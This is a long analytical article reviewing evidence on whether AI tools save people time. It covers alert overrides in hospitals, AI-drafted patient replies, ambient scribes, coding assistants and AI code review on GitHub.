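An override can also follow a useful alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, or 88%, the doctor chose a reason that named another step: repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient. The records don't show how many doctors followed through, but counting all 742 overrides as failures would be wrong.

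Accepted alerts are not much easier to interpret than overridden ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counted an identical prescription repeated within 48 hours as an override, because many doctors who had apparently accepted a warning later prescribed the same drug again.

A very high override rate does at least show that a hospital's alerts are poorly targeted. Prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug-allergy alerts they received in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy, so many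 of the alerts were probably false alarms.

If each alert took ten seconds to dismiss, the year's alerts would have taken prescribers 282 hours. They accepted 1,074 alerts, so they would have spent about 16 minutes on alerts for each one they accepted.

The same data suggest that habit played a part. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of those about milder ones. The gap would probably be larger if they had been weighing each alert, unless the serious alerts were nearly as irrelevant as the rest. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often saw the alerts coming and picked a meaningless reason to get past them. This is a problem for the few alerts that matter. Masud and colleagues cite research that associates inappropriate overrides with a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs.

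### What happens as alerts multiply

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) provides the best estimate of how clinicians' responses change with the number of alerts. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received more than a million reminders about care such as vaccines and screening tests. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year rose by five percentage points.

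A 30% drop in acceptance with each added reminder is large enough that extra reminders can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders a visit and accepts 20% of them, which is close to the medians in the study. The clinician then accepts 0.6 reminders per visit. A fourth reminder would lower acceptance to 14%, or 0.56 reminders per visit, and a fifth would lower it to 9.8%, or 0.49.

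This holds only if the extra reminders cause the drop. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not vary the number of reminders, so clinicians who got more reminders may also have got less useful ones. The researchers adjusted for how ill each clinician's patients were, but that does not rule out this explanation. They also cite earlier research, including a systematic review, that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

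Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians with more patients or more visits a year were no less likely to accept reminders, so being busy in general did not seem to matter. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months either, as it would have if people simply got used to them. An earlier study they cite did find such a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients into a clinical trial. But in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024. Those alerts warned that a patient's genes affected how the body handles a common type of painkiller, and there were only 2,361 of them in five years. Clinicians can apparently keep reading an alert for years if it is specific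 and rare.

Doctors can still override a rare type of alert often when it arrives among thousands of others. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, warnings about drugs and kidney function made up 2% of 197,288 alerts over three years. Prescribers who got more than 20 of these warnings overrode 90.5%, compared with an average of 70% among those who got fewer. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of the overrides appropriate, so the doctors were dismissing many warnings they should have followed.

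When alerts become unmanageable, staff may turn them off. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the covid-19 pandemic, after nurses complained of too many. EHRIntelligence reports that at 24 hospitals using the model, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% around that time, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. This happened without any change to the model, because the patients were different. In the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of 48 studies found mainly negative effects from alerts, and in some of them staff deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms.

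### Tools that remove items

Sepsis alerts add checks that nobody used to make. Tools that remove items from a queue people already read in full can save time even if they are no more accurate than the sepsis model.

Implantable loop recorders, for example, send clinics many false alarms. These small devices sit under the skin, record the heart's rhythm for up to three years, and send suspicious episodes to a clinic for staff to review. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026) followed 445 patients at four Scottish hospitals before and after the hospitals switched on an AI filter from the manufacturer, Medtronic. The number of alerts that staff reviewed fell by 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509.

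The filter accounts for only part of this drop. It removed 1,007 of the 3,516 alerts that would otherwise have reached staff in the second period, or 29%. The rest of the drop, 745 alerts, came from the devices sending fewer alerts, and without a control group the cause is unknown. Since 7% of the patients generated more than 90% of the alerts, a change in the health or device settings of a few patients could explain it. At one hospital, the number of alerts for review rose from 112 to 147 despite the filter.

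Alexander and colleagues estimate that reviewing the 1,007 filtered alerts would have taken 185 to 218 hours, or about four hours a week across the four hospitals. They did not time their own staff, but relied on earlier research that found each alert took 11 to 13 minutes. The study's dates are also inconsistent, because the article reports a full year of results after the hospitals switched on the filter in late May 2025, but it was published in April 2026. The direction of the effect is believable, but a better study is needed to establish its size.

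*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared breast cancer screening with and without AI among 461,818 women in Germany. Two radiologists there normally read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either finds something suspicious, the case goes to a consensus conference. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net", which raised an alert when a radiologist was about to pass an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious.

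Radiologists using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with no tag and 99 seconds on those that the safety net flagged. Cancer detection was 17.6% higher than without AI, and about as many cases went to consensus conferences as without it. But the researchers could not time the radiologists who worked without AI, and mammograms that the AI tags as normal may be quick to read anyway, so we can't tell from the 16 seconds how much time the tag saved.

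The safety net adds alerts, and radiologists saw 2,233 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Its precision was therefore 9%, lower than the first sepsis model's 12% at Michigan. But the alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, and at 99 seconds each they would account for only about 61 hours of reading among 260,739 women. They also appeared only after a radiologist had judged the examination normal, so at least one reader had been about to miss each of the 204 cancers, though the second reader might have caught some of them. By contrast, most of the sepsis model's correct alerts were for patients who got prompt treatment anyway.

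Radiologists in the German study still read every examination. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that letting the AI alone handle the examinations it tagged normal would have removed more than half of the reading. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and 19% fewer cases would have gone to consensus. But radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group, and those women would have been told their results were clear.

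Removing items therefore causes a different kind of problem from adding alerts. Staff notice and complain about false alarms because they are interrupted by them, but nobody sees that a filter has wrongly removed something unless someone checks the removed items or the patient later falls ill. Alexander and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after the filter suppressed their alerts. The filter does let through certain potentially serious events, such as irregular rhythms that last more than an hour, which should limit the harm.

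### How much time is there to save

A tool that halves the work of a task saves little if the task is a small part of the job. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated the saving for Norway, where two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The median reading took 25 seconds and the mean was 41. Even at a generous one minute each, readings made up only 9% of the total work of radiologists at the country's 16 breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would reduce that to 4.5%, saving the equivalent of 3.3 full-time radiologists nationwide.

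Radiologists spend an estimated hour on each woman they recall for further tests. Replacing one reader with AI saves a minute per woman screened, so the saving disappears if AI leads to one extra recall for every 60 women. Norway's recall rate was 3.2%, so a rise to about 4.9% would cancel the saving. Hovda and colleagues give the example of a rise to 5.5%, which would add 4.6 full-time radiologists' worth of work and leave the centres busier than before. If a reading takes 41 seconds instead of a minute, a recall rate of about 4.3% would cancel the saving.

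Recall rates did not rise in Germany, where radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. A Norwegian programme with similar results would keep its time savings, but its radiologists would still work more than 95% of their previous hours.

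## AI drafts that people must read and correct

When an AI system drafts a document, the person responsible for the document writes less and reads more. They have to understand the draft, check it against the facts, and then send, edit or discard it. If they discard it, they have spent time reading it and must still write the document themselves.

On average, then, drafts save time only if

share of drafts used × (writing time − editing time) > reading time

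Suppose a reply takes 90 seconds to write from scratch, while an AI draft takes 15 seconds to read and, if it is usable, another 30 seconds to edit. Someone who reads every draft and uses them all saves 45 seconds a reply. Someone who uses one in four breaks even, and someone who uses one in five loses three seconds a reply on average.

### Drafted replies to patients

In two of the main studies of AI-drafted replies to patient messages, American clinicians used the drafts about one-fifth of the time. Patients send these messages through online portals, and the number more than doubled during the covid-19 pandemic. In 2023 hospitals began testing a tool from Epic Systems, the company behind the sepsis model, that uses GPT-4 to draft replies. The clinician sees the draft next to the patient's message and can start from it or from a blank page.

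In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. When an AI draft was available, clinicians started their reply from it 20% of the time on average. The mean time from opening a message to sending the reply was 260 seconds before the trial and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could be due to chance.

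NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of tens of thousands of messages in which clinicians used 19.4% of the AI drafts. Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for other replies. Even if the draft caused the whole 24-second difference, the saving averages less than five seconds per message that came with a draft. A clinician who spent six seconds looking at each unused draft would lose that saving.

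The best evidence on reading time comes from UC San Diego. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) examined 10,679 replies. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of 52 volunteer primary care physicians to get drafts immediately and the other 27 to get them three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who got none. With drafts, reading time rose by 21.8% and replies became 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance. Reading time ran from opening the patient's message to starting a reply, so it included any time spent on the draft.

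Physicians in the first group started with medians of 26 seconds of reading and 70 of writing, so the changes amount to about four seconds less writing and about six seconds more reading. The drafts may not have caused all of the increase in reading time. In the delayed group, median reading time rose from 25 to 29 seconds in the three weeks before anyone in that group had drafts, while it rose by one second among the 70 colleagues.

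Tai-Seale and colleagues also printed some drafts beside the replies physicians sent. One draft, written for a patient with a sore elbow, suggested an X-ray or physical therapy, although the tool was not supposed to give clinical advice. The physician kept the opening sentence, about the patient's knee, and explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless there had been an injury. Another draft offered to prescribe the dose the pharmacy had in stock. The physician kept the greeting and the good wishes for a trip to Thailand, but replaced the offer with a question about side effects. In both cases the physician was spared typing pleasantries but still had to do the medical thinking.

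### What happens when the draft is discarded

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes drafts that clinicians used from drafts they opened and mostly deleted. At a Dutch academic hospital, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies and started from the AI draft in 58% of them. In more than half of those cases, they kept hardly any of it. The table gives median times, so reading and writing times do not add up exactly to the total.

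| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading (seconds) | Writing (seconds) | Total (seconds) | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 | 34 |
| From a draft, under 10% word match | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 | 37 |
| From a draft, at least 10% word match | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 | 54 |

Clinicians who kept a reasonable amount of an AI draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing than those who started from scratch, but 19 more seconds reading. Their total time was not significantly different. Clinicians who deleted most of the draft took 14 seconds longer than those who ignored it from the start.

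Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so some of these differences may reflect the messages rather than the tool. Clinicians who started from a blank reply also had a draft on the screen, and glancing at it takes time. Unlike the San Diego trial, the study can't show how long the same clinicians would have taken without the tool.

The last column suggests that longer replies used up some of the time saved. Replies based on a usable draft were about 60% longer than those written from scratch. When the draft was short, at 15 to 42 words, clinicians sent a median of 35 words, almost the same length as a reply written from scratch, and finished in 117 seconds, which was 40 seconds faster. There were only 53 short drafts, and they may have answered easier questions, but drafts plausibly speed up a reply of a given length and clinicians then send more text. Patients may like the longer replies,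 but the extra length doesn't reduce the clinician's workload.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Clinicians in live trials used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, and measured time savings were inconsistent. In one trial included in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

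Some staff do save time. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a longer pilot in which response time fell by an average of 13 seconds. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians 3. Support staff probably handle more routine requests, for which a generic answer is good enough, but the difference could also come from how each group used the tool.

### Ambient scribes

The savings are clearer for ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note about it. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American health systems. Per eight hours of scheduled patient care, those with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation (a 10% reduction) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall (3%).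 The smaller fall in total time suggests that some of the saved minutes went into other work in the record, which Rotenstein and colleagues suggest could include checking notes for accuracy or answering patients' messages.

Time spent on the record outside working hours did not fall significantly. Clinicians saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Those who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved more documentation time, 27 minutes, but only about a third of clinicians with a scribe used it that often. At four of the five health systems, clinicians had opted in, so those who expected to benefit are probably overrepresented.

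Randomised trials avoid most of that problem, and they also find savings, though not for every product. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. Relative to the control group, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and by 1.7% with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, though the smaller fall could have been chance. Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, and their notes were of typical length, Nabla cut the time spent on each note by about a third.

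UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second trial, which randomly assigned 66 clinicians to receive a scribe in one of three waves. Wang and Wang put the time saved at 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, per eight hours of patient time. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that scribe use in an emergency department was associated with 73 seconds (28%) less documentation time per patient, but doctors there chose when to use the tool and may have picked the patients it suited.

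*Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combines 17 studies that counted the time spent reviewing and editing. Sixteen found that documentation time fell; the exception was a study of patient messages. However, the savings varied greatly between studies, and the pattern of results suggests that small studies with disappointing findings may be missing from the literature.

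Scribes save more time than message drafts, probably because the doctor has just had the conversation that the note describes and can check the note mostly from memory. To check a reply about a test result or a prescription, the doctor may have to open the patient's record and work out the answer anyway. Notes also take longer to write than messages, so there is more time to save.

Clinicians still need to check the notes that AI scribes draft. Wang and Wang cite a review of 356 AI-written notes, of which 18% left something out and 11.5% contained something invented. In 5.3% of the notes, an error could have caused serious or imminent harm if nobody had corrected it. Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure how many errors remained after clinicians signed their notes, so clinicians may have saved some of the 16 minutes by checking too little.

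### Developers working on their own code

METR's 2025 study of software developers is the best-known measurement of AI slowing people down. In it, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 issues, such as bugs to fix and features to add, in open-source projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each issue. With the tools of early 2025, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

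These developers both requested and reviewed the AI's code, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Much of their prompting, waiting and reading therefore produced nothing they could use. They also knew the projects well enough to do the work quickly by hand, which left less time for AI to save. Lijo cites an earlier experiment in which developers using GitHub Copilot finished a self-contained programming task in 56% less time. A self-contained task has fewer unwritten requirements for the AI to miss. Neither figure includes the time other people later spend reviewing the code.

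Lijo re-analysed METR's data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages the times. Without a correction for a chance imbalance between the issues done with AI and those done without, the slowdown was 34%. These averages reveal little about individual issues. AI could have helped on as few as 3% of them or as many as 82%. The range is wide because developers did each issue only once, with or without AI, and nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. AI may have saved a little time on most issues and added a lot on a few.

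In February 2026 METR published results from a follow-up with newer tools. Developers who had taken part in the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, though the estimate ranged from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR warned that the participants and tasks were no longer representative. Some developers would not join because they would have had to do part of their work without AI, and many who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. If AI helped most on the missing tasks, the true speedup was larger than 18%. Developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once while doing something else, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

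The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what AI coding tools do now. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because companies often rely on such estimates when deciding whether to buy a tool.

### Slower work can be better work

Extra time can be worthwhile if it improves the result. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians written cases and asked how they would manage each patient. Physicians with GPT-4 took 119 seconds longer per case than those with their usual resources and scored 6.5 percentage points higher on reasoning. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case for longer. Whether the improvement justifies two more minutes of a doctor's time depends on how serious the consequences of a worse decision would be, as in the break-even calculation.

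*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial in Kyoto that measured both the time taken to prepare documents and their quality. Seventeen physicians prepared discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented eye patients, eight by editing AI drafts and nine by writing from scratch. Experts who didn't know which documents had begun as AI drafts then rated them all out of 10.

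| Document | Time by hand | Change with AI draft | Score by hand | Score of edited draft | Score of unedited draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | about 446 seconds | 59 seconds faster | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | about 170 seconds | 53 seconds slower | 6.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

With so few physicians, neither difference in time was statistically significant. For both documents, the edited drafts scored higher on quality than either the physicians' own writing or the unedited AI drafts, although the advantage over summaries physicians wrote themselves was not significant in the main analysis. Editing the referral drafts took physicians about a minute longer than writing the letters themselves but produced considerably better letters, so measuring only time would have made the drafts look like a failure.

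Takayama and colleagues suggest that a summary fits a fixed template, while a referral letter varies more and needs rewriting to suit the physician. The order of the tasks may also have contributed, since everyone wrote the summary first. Physicians working by hand therefore had the patient's history fresh in their minds when they began the letter. Those with AI had done less of that work and may have had to review the history before they could finish the letter.

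### Why felt effort and measured time differ

At Stanford, clinicians' average score for the mental load of their work fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, even though replies took no less time. They also reported less exhaustion. Their mistaken belief that drafts saved time was about as strong after five weeks of using the tool as it was before the trial.

The eight pharmacists in the trial's primary care clinics used 44% of the drafts, more than any other group, and were the most likely to recommend the tool. The seven who answered the surveys reported a fall in mental load from 60 to 37.5 and strongly agreed that the drafts saved time. Yet the pharmacists took an average of 54 seconds longer per reply than before, and they spent almost all of the extra time reading. With only eight people, the increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the time saving they perceived.

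A task can become less tiring without becoming shorter, so the Stanford clinicians may have been right about their mental load. METR's developers were wrong about time, which can be measured directly. Hospitals and companies that treat a lower mental load as spare time may give people more work than they can fit into the day.

One reason for the difference is that starting from a blank page takes effort. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that a draft may reduce this effort even when the total time stays the same, though they did not measure it. Another reason is the drafts' empathetic wording, which one of the San Diego physicians liked because "it makes me feel better sending it". The extra reading is also easier to overlook than the chore of writing a reply. At six seconds a message, it adds only two minutes a day for a doctor who answers 20 messages.

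Some of the reported relief may be due to which clinicians answered the surveys. Only 73 of the 162 Stanford clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group. The trial of two scribes provides better evidence because it had a control group. Physicians with DAX Copilot saved no significant time on their notes, but their reported task load fell by 40 points on a 400-point scale relative to the control group. With Nabla, which did save time, it fell by 32 points. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so enthusiasm could still explain part of the effect, but time saved evidently can't explain all of it. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, similarly concluded in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time savings were too modest to fully account for changes in burnout.

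### Which drafts save time

The most promising drafts replace a lot of writing and need little investigation to check, such as a note about a conversation the doctor has just had, or a document with a fixed structure that takes a long time to write. Wang and Wang describe a Japanese hospital where the median time for a rehabilitation discharge summary fell from 23 minutes to 10. The drafts still needed careful reading, because 9 of the 11 summaries that staff examined for safety contained at least one error that a therapist had to check.

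The length of draft patient messages seems to matter. At NYU, shorter drafts were more likely to be used, and the short Dutch drafts were also the quickest to finish. Guo and colleagues associate better drafts with giving the model more context, such as the doctor's most recent assessment and plan. The added context could reduce editing, but the doctor must still check that the model has applied the plan correctly.

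AI tools can also shorten the reading that comes before writing. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 clinicians received AI summaries of patients' earlier notes, and the time they spent reviewing records fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds. Those who had been slowest improved the most. Summaries may suit slow readers, but the study had no control group, and these clinicians' times might have fallen anyway, as unusually high times tend to do.

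A draft also has to sound like the person who will sign it. Researchers at Dartmouth used more than 610,000 patient messages to estimate how much clinicians would edit drafts from different models. According to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, the best models reduced the expected editing by 25 to 26%, and the researchers concluded that larger gains would require drafts tailored to each clinician's preferences and style. The researchers have not yet measured actual editing time, according to Patient Care Online (2026). A draft that needs a quarter less editing could still take longer overall if the clinician must read it closely to find what to change.

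## Code review when AI writes and reviews the code

Software projects use code review to catch mistakes before a change reaches users, and people who did not write the change do most of the work. On the website GitHub, an author opens a pull request with the edited code and a description. Automated tests run, and a maintainer reads the code. The maintainer merges the change, closes the request or asks for revisions. The author revises the code by adding commits (saved sets of edits), and the maintainer has to review it again. Some projects also have an AI reviewer that comments on the code soon after the request arrives.

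| Step | Who spends time on it | What AI can change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the change | Author | An assistant or agent writes much of the code |
| Automated tests | Author, if a test fails | Agents can repair some failures |
| First comments | Author, who answers them | An AI reviewer posts them within minutes |
| Deciding whether to merge | Maintainer | A summary may shorten the reading |
| Revisions | Author and maintainer | Better first versions need fewer rounds |
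| Upkeep after merging | Maintainer | There is more code to look after |

AI saves the author the most time in the first row, while the maintainer's work is mostly in the last three.

### More contributions from less active authors

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compares open-source projects with and without Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. The comparison was possible because the Copilot preview, released in June 2021, officially supported only five programming languages. The study uses Microsoft's projects because Microsoft staff had early access. Of these, 1,660 mainly used a supported language, such as Python, and 1,095 mainly used another, such as Java.

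Projects in supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than the comparison projects. Authors also made 2.4% more follow-up commits for a given number of pull requests. The researchers treat these commits as a sign that the submitted code was of lower quality, though stricter reviewing would also increase them.

The researchers also followed 1,699 individual contributors. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter, the "core" contributors, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. Core contributors at Microsoft had reviewed about 166 pull requests a year, so the increase was about ten reviews a year.

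Xu and colleagues conclude that reviewing took core contributors away from their own coding, but the extra reviews are unlikely to have taken enough time to explain the whole drop. They estimate that each core contributor did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, because the study defined core contributors by how many commits they had made before the release, and unusually busy people tend to become less busy. A comparison with equally active people working in the other languages would remove this effect, but the published equations don't make clear whether the study made one.

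The researchers also could not see who used Copilot, and the increase in reviews was significant only at the 10% level. The preview ran on a descendant of GPT-3 and mostly completed code as people typed, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to the effects of current tools.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found much larger effects with newer AI tools. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, the study matched people who adopted AI tools with similarly active people a year earlier. About half a year after adopting agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, adopters changed 741% more lines of code a week and opened 65% more pull requests, but their projects' releases rose by only 20%.

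If all those lines went into pull requests, the average request became about five times as long. Some of the extra length may be due to coding agents' tendency to write verbose code. Demirer and colleagues attribute the much smaller rise in releases to stages that people still carry out, including review. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern of results and did not time any reviews. Fixed release schedules could also keep the number of releases from rising with the amount of code.

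Commits increased most among the developers who had been least active, by 217%, compared with 62% among the most active. This matters to maintainers if less active developers' code needs more review.

Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, found that pull requests made with AI coding agents took more work to review when they came from less experienced developers. They examined 22,953 such requests from 1,719 developers, whom they split into two equal groups by number of commits relative to the age of their GitHub account. Requests from the less experienced group had 2.15 times as many commits and changed 1.47 times as many files. They received 4.52 times as many review comments, had a 31% lower acceptance rate, and took 5.16 times as long to resolve.

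The absolute differences are less dramatic. For routine maintenance changes, less experienced authors received an average of 0.86 review comments per request, compared with 0.13 for experienced ones. Their requests took 2.83 days, compared with 0.61 for experienced authors. Most of that time could be waiting, so maintainers did not necessarily work five times as long.

Asdaque and colleagues read the 15 most heavily reviewed feature requests from the less experienced group to find out what had gone wrong. In one, the author apparently could not reproduce the project's test environment at home and kept submitting new timeout settings to see whether the tests would pass. In another, the author struggled to make a working feature comply with the project's privacy rules. In each case, the AI had written plausible code, but it and the author both lacked knowledge of the project.

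Novices have always needed more help, and the study did not include any who worked without AI, so it can't show that AI made their requests worse. Commit rate is also a rough measure of experience. Someone who has agents make hundreds of commits counts as experienced, and frequent committers may often be working on their own projects, where they can merge changes with little discussion. Still, if AI increases contributions most among people whose code needs the most review, the average request will take longer to review even if nobody's work gets worse.

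### Why curl ended its bug bounty

Curl's maintainers had more trouble with security reports than with code. The project began paying rewards for vulnerabilities in April 2019, and by January 2026 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed ones. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg explains that the maintainers stopped paying rewards because by 2025 fewer than 5% of reports described real vulnerabilities, and some of the false ones took a long time to refute.

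Stenberg blamed three trends: obvious AI-written junk, a decline in the quality of more respectable-looking reports, presumably because AI had misled their authors, and reporters who argued at length that their finding was critical but rarely offered a fix. The maintainers ended the rewards to remove the incentive to invent vulnerabilities, and moved reporting from the bug-bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub. They decided against charging a fee per report because payments and disputes would create more work and a fee might deter people with real findings.

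Pull requests had not caused the same problem. Their code can be tested automatically, and curl's maintainers spend no time on a pull request until it has passed about 200 automated jobs. A vulnerability report is a claim in prose, so someone has to read and investigate it. This difference suggests that AI-written submissions take the least reviewer time when the project can test them automatically first.

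Unlike curl, other open-source projects that paid rewards, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had flat or slightly falling report volumes, according to HackerOne's figures. Rewards therefore can't fully explain the surge in reports at curl, though Stenberg suspected they were a large part of the cause.

The junk reports to curl stopped after the rewards ended. According to *High-Quality Chaos*, the project returned to HackerOne in March 2026 because GitHub had not been good enough for handling reports. Ending the rewards may not be the only reason the reports improved. *High-Quality Chaos* describes an informal poll in which maintainers of dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, reported the same shift to more and better reports. Better AI tools probably accounted for some of the improvement at curl too.

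### Adding an AI reviewer

If AI produces more code than people can read, projects can use AI to read it. GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, introduced in February 2025, comments on individual lines, summarises the change and suggests corrections, but a person decides whether to merge.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compares 689 maintainers who used Copilot as an AI reviewer with 1,902 who did not. The data cover about 975,000 pull requests to Python projects over the two years to February 2026. After adopting the AI reviewer, maintainers handled 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each, or about 25% more comments in total. Some of those comments may be Copilot's own.

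Requests from human accounts rose by 8% on average and requests from bots by 5%. The number of human requests jumped in the first month but later fell below the comparison group's, while bot requests kept rising. Human requests also became smaller, with 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer files.

Maintainers merged human pull requests at a 4.2% higher rate when Copilot had reviewed them, but merged bot pull requests at a 21.5% lower rate. When the researchers instead grouped human and bot requests together and accounted for their size, Copilot's review was associated with a 15.7% higher merge rate for a request of average size, and about 13% higher for one with twice as many added lines. The estimated benefit therefore depends heavily on the choice of model.

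The typical maintainer in the study reviewed only about 1.4 requests a month (an average taken on a logarithmic scale), so for many maintainers a 10% rise means one extra request every few months. The same rise would be a heavier burden for the small number who review hundreds.

#### Did the AI reviewer cause the increase?

Xu and colleagues call the launch of Copilot Reviewer a natural experiment, but maintainers or their organisations chose whether and when to use it. They may have switched it on because they were starting a busy period. That would produce the study's pattern of a jump in human requests in the first month followed by a decline.

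Demirer and colleagues found similar bursts of activity when developers adopted non-AI tools. People who subscribed to GitHub Pro or started using Docker, a software-packaging tool, became much more active for a few weeks. The GitHub Pro subscribers then returned to normal, while the Docker users stayed slightly more active. The first-month jump in requests is therefore weak evidence that contributors were responding to the AI reviewer.

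How the study identified adopters adds to this problem. It counted maintainers as adopters from the first time Copilot reviewed a request they handled, so those who handled many requests had more chances to be counted. The researchers left out that first request to reduce the bias. They also got similar results when they excluded project owners' requests to their own projects. Neither step rules out that maintainers adopted the tool just as their workload was about to grow.

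Because many maintainers used Copilot only occasionally, another check measured the share of each maintainer's requests that it reviewed. The estimated effect on human requests was 0.216, with a standard error of 0.234. The results table marks this estimate as highly significant, but an estimate smaller than its standard error could easily be due to chance. Either the table contains a mistake or the check does not support the finding.

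The rise in bot requests is weak evidence about AI-written code. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they opened 1.7% of all pull requests. Most of the others follow fixed rules, such as opening a request when a library needs updating. A maintainer who sets up an AI reviewer may be automating other tasks at the same time, which would increase bot requests even if the reviewer had no effect. Code that people write with AI and submit from their own accounts counts as human.

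The merge rates have a different flaw. Xu and colleagues compared bot requests that Copilot had reviewed with all requests it had not reviewed, including those from people. If maintainers generally take longer over bot requests, the reviewed bot requests would look slow even if Copilot made no difference. Human requests could look fast for the same reason. A fair test would compare reviewed with unreviewed requests separately for bots and people.

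The study therefore provides no good evidence that an AI reviewer reduces the number of requests a maintainer has to handle, and only weak evidence that it increases that number. It also did not measure how long maintainers spent on each review, so their total working time could have risen or fallen.

#### How reviews can get quicker while the load grows

AI review can shorten the time before a pull request is merged without saving the maintainer time, because much of that period is spent waiting. An AI reviewer comments within minutes, so the author can fix a simple mistake the same day instead of waiting for a maintainer to notice it. But the maintainer must still understand the change, consider the AI's comments and decide whether the change belongs in the project.

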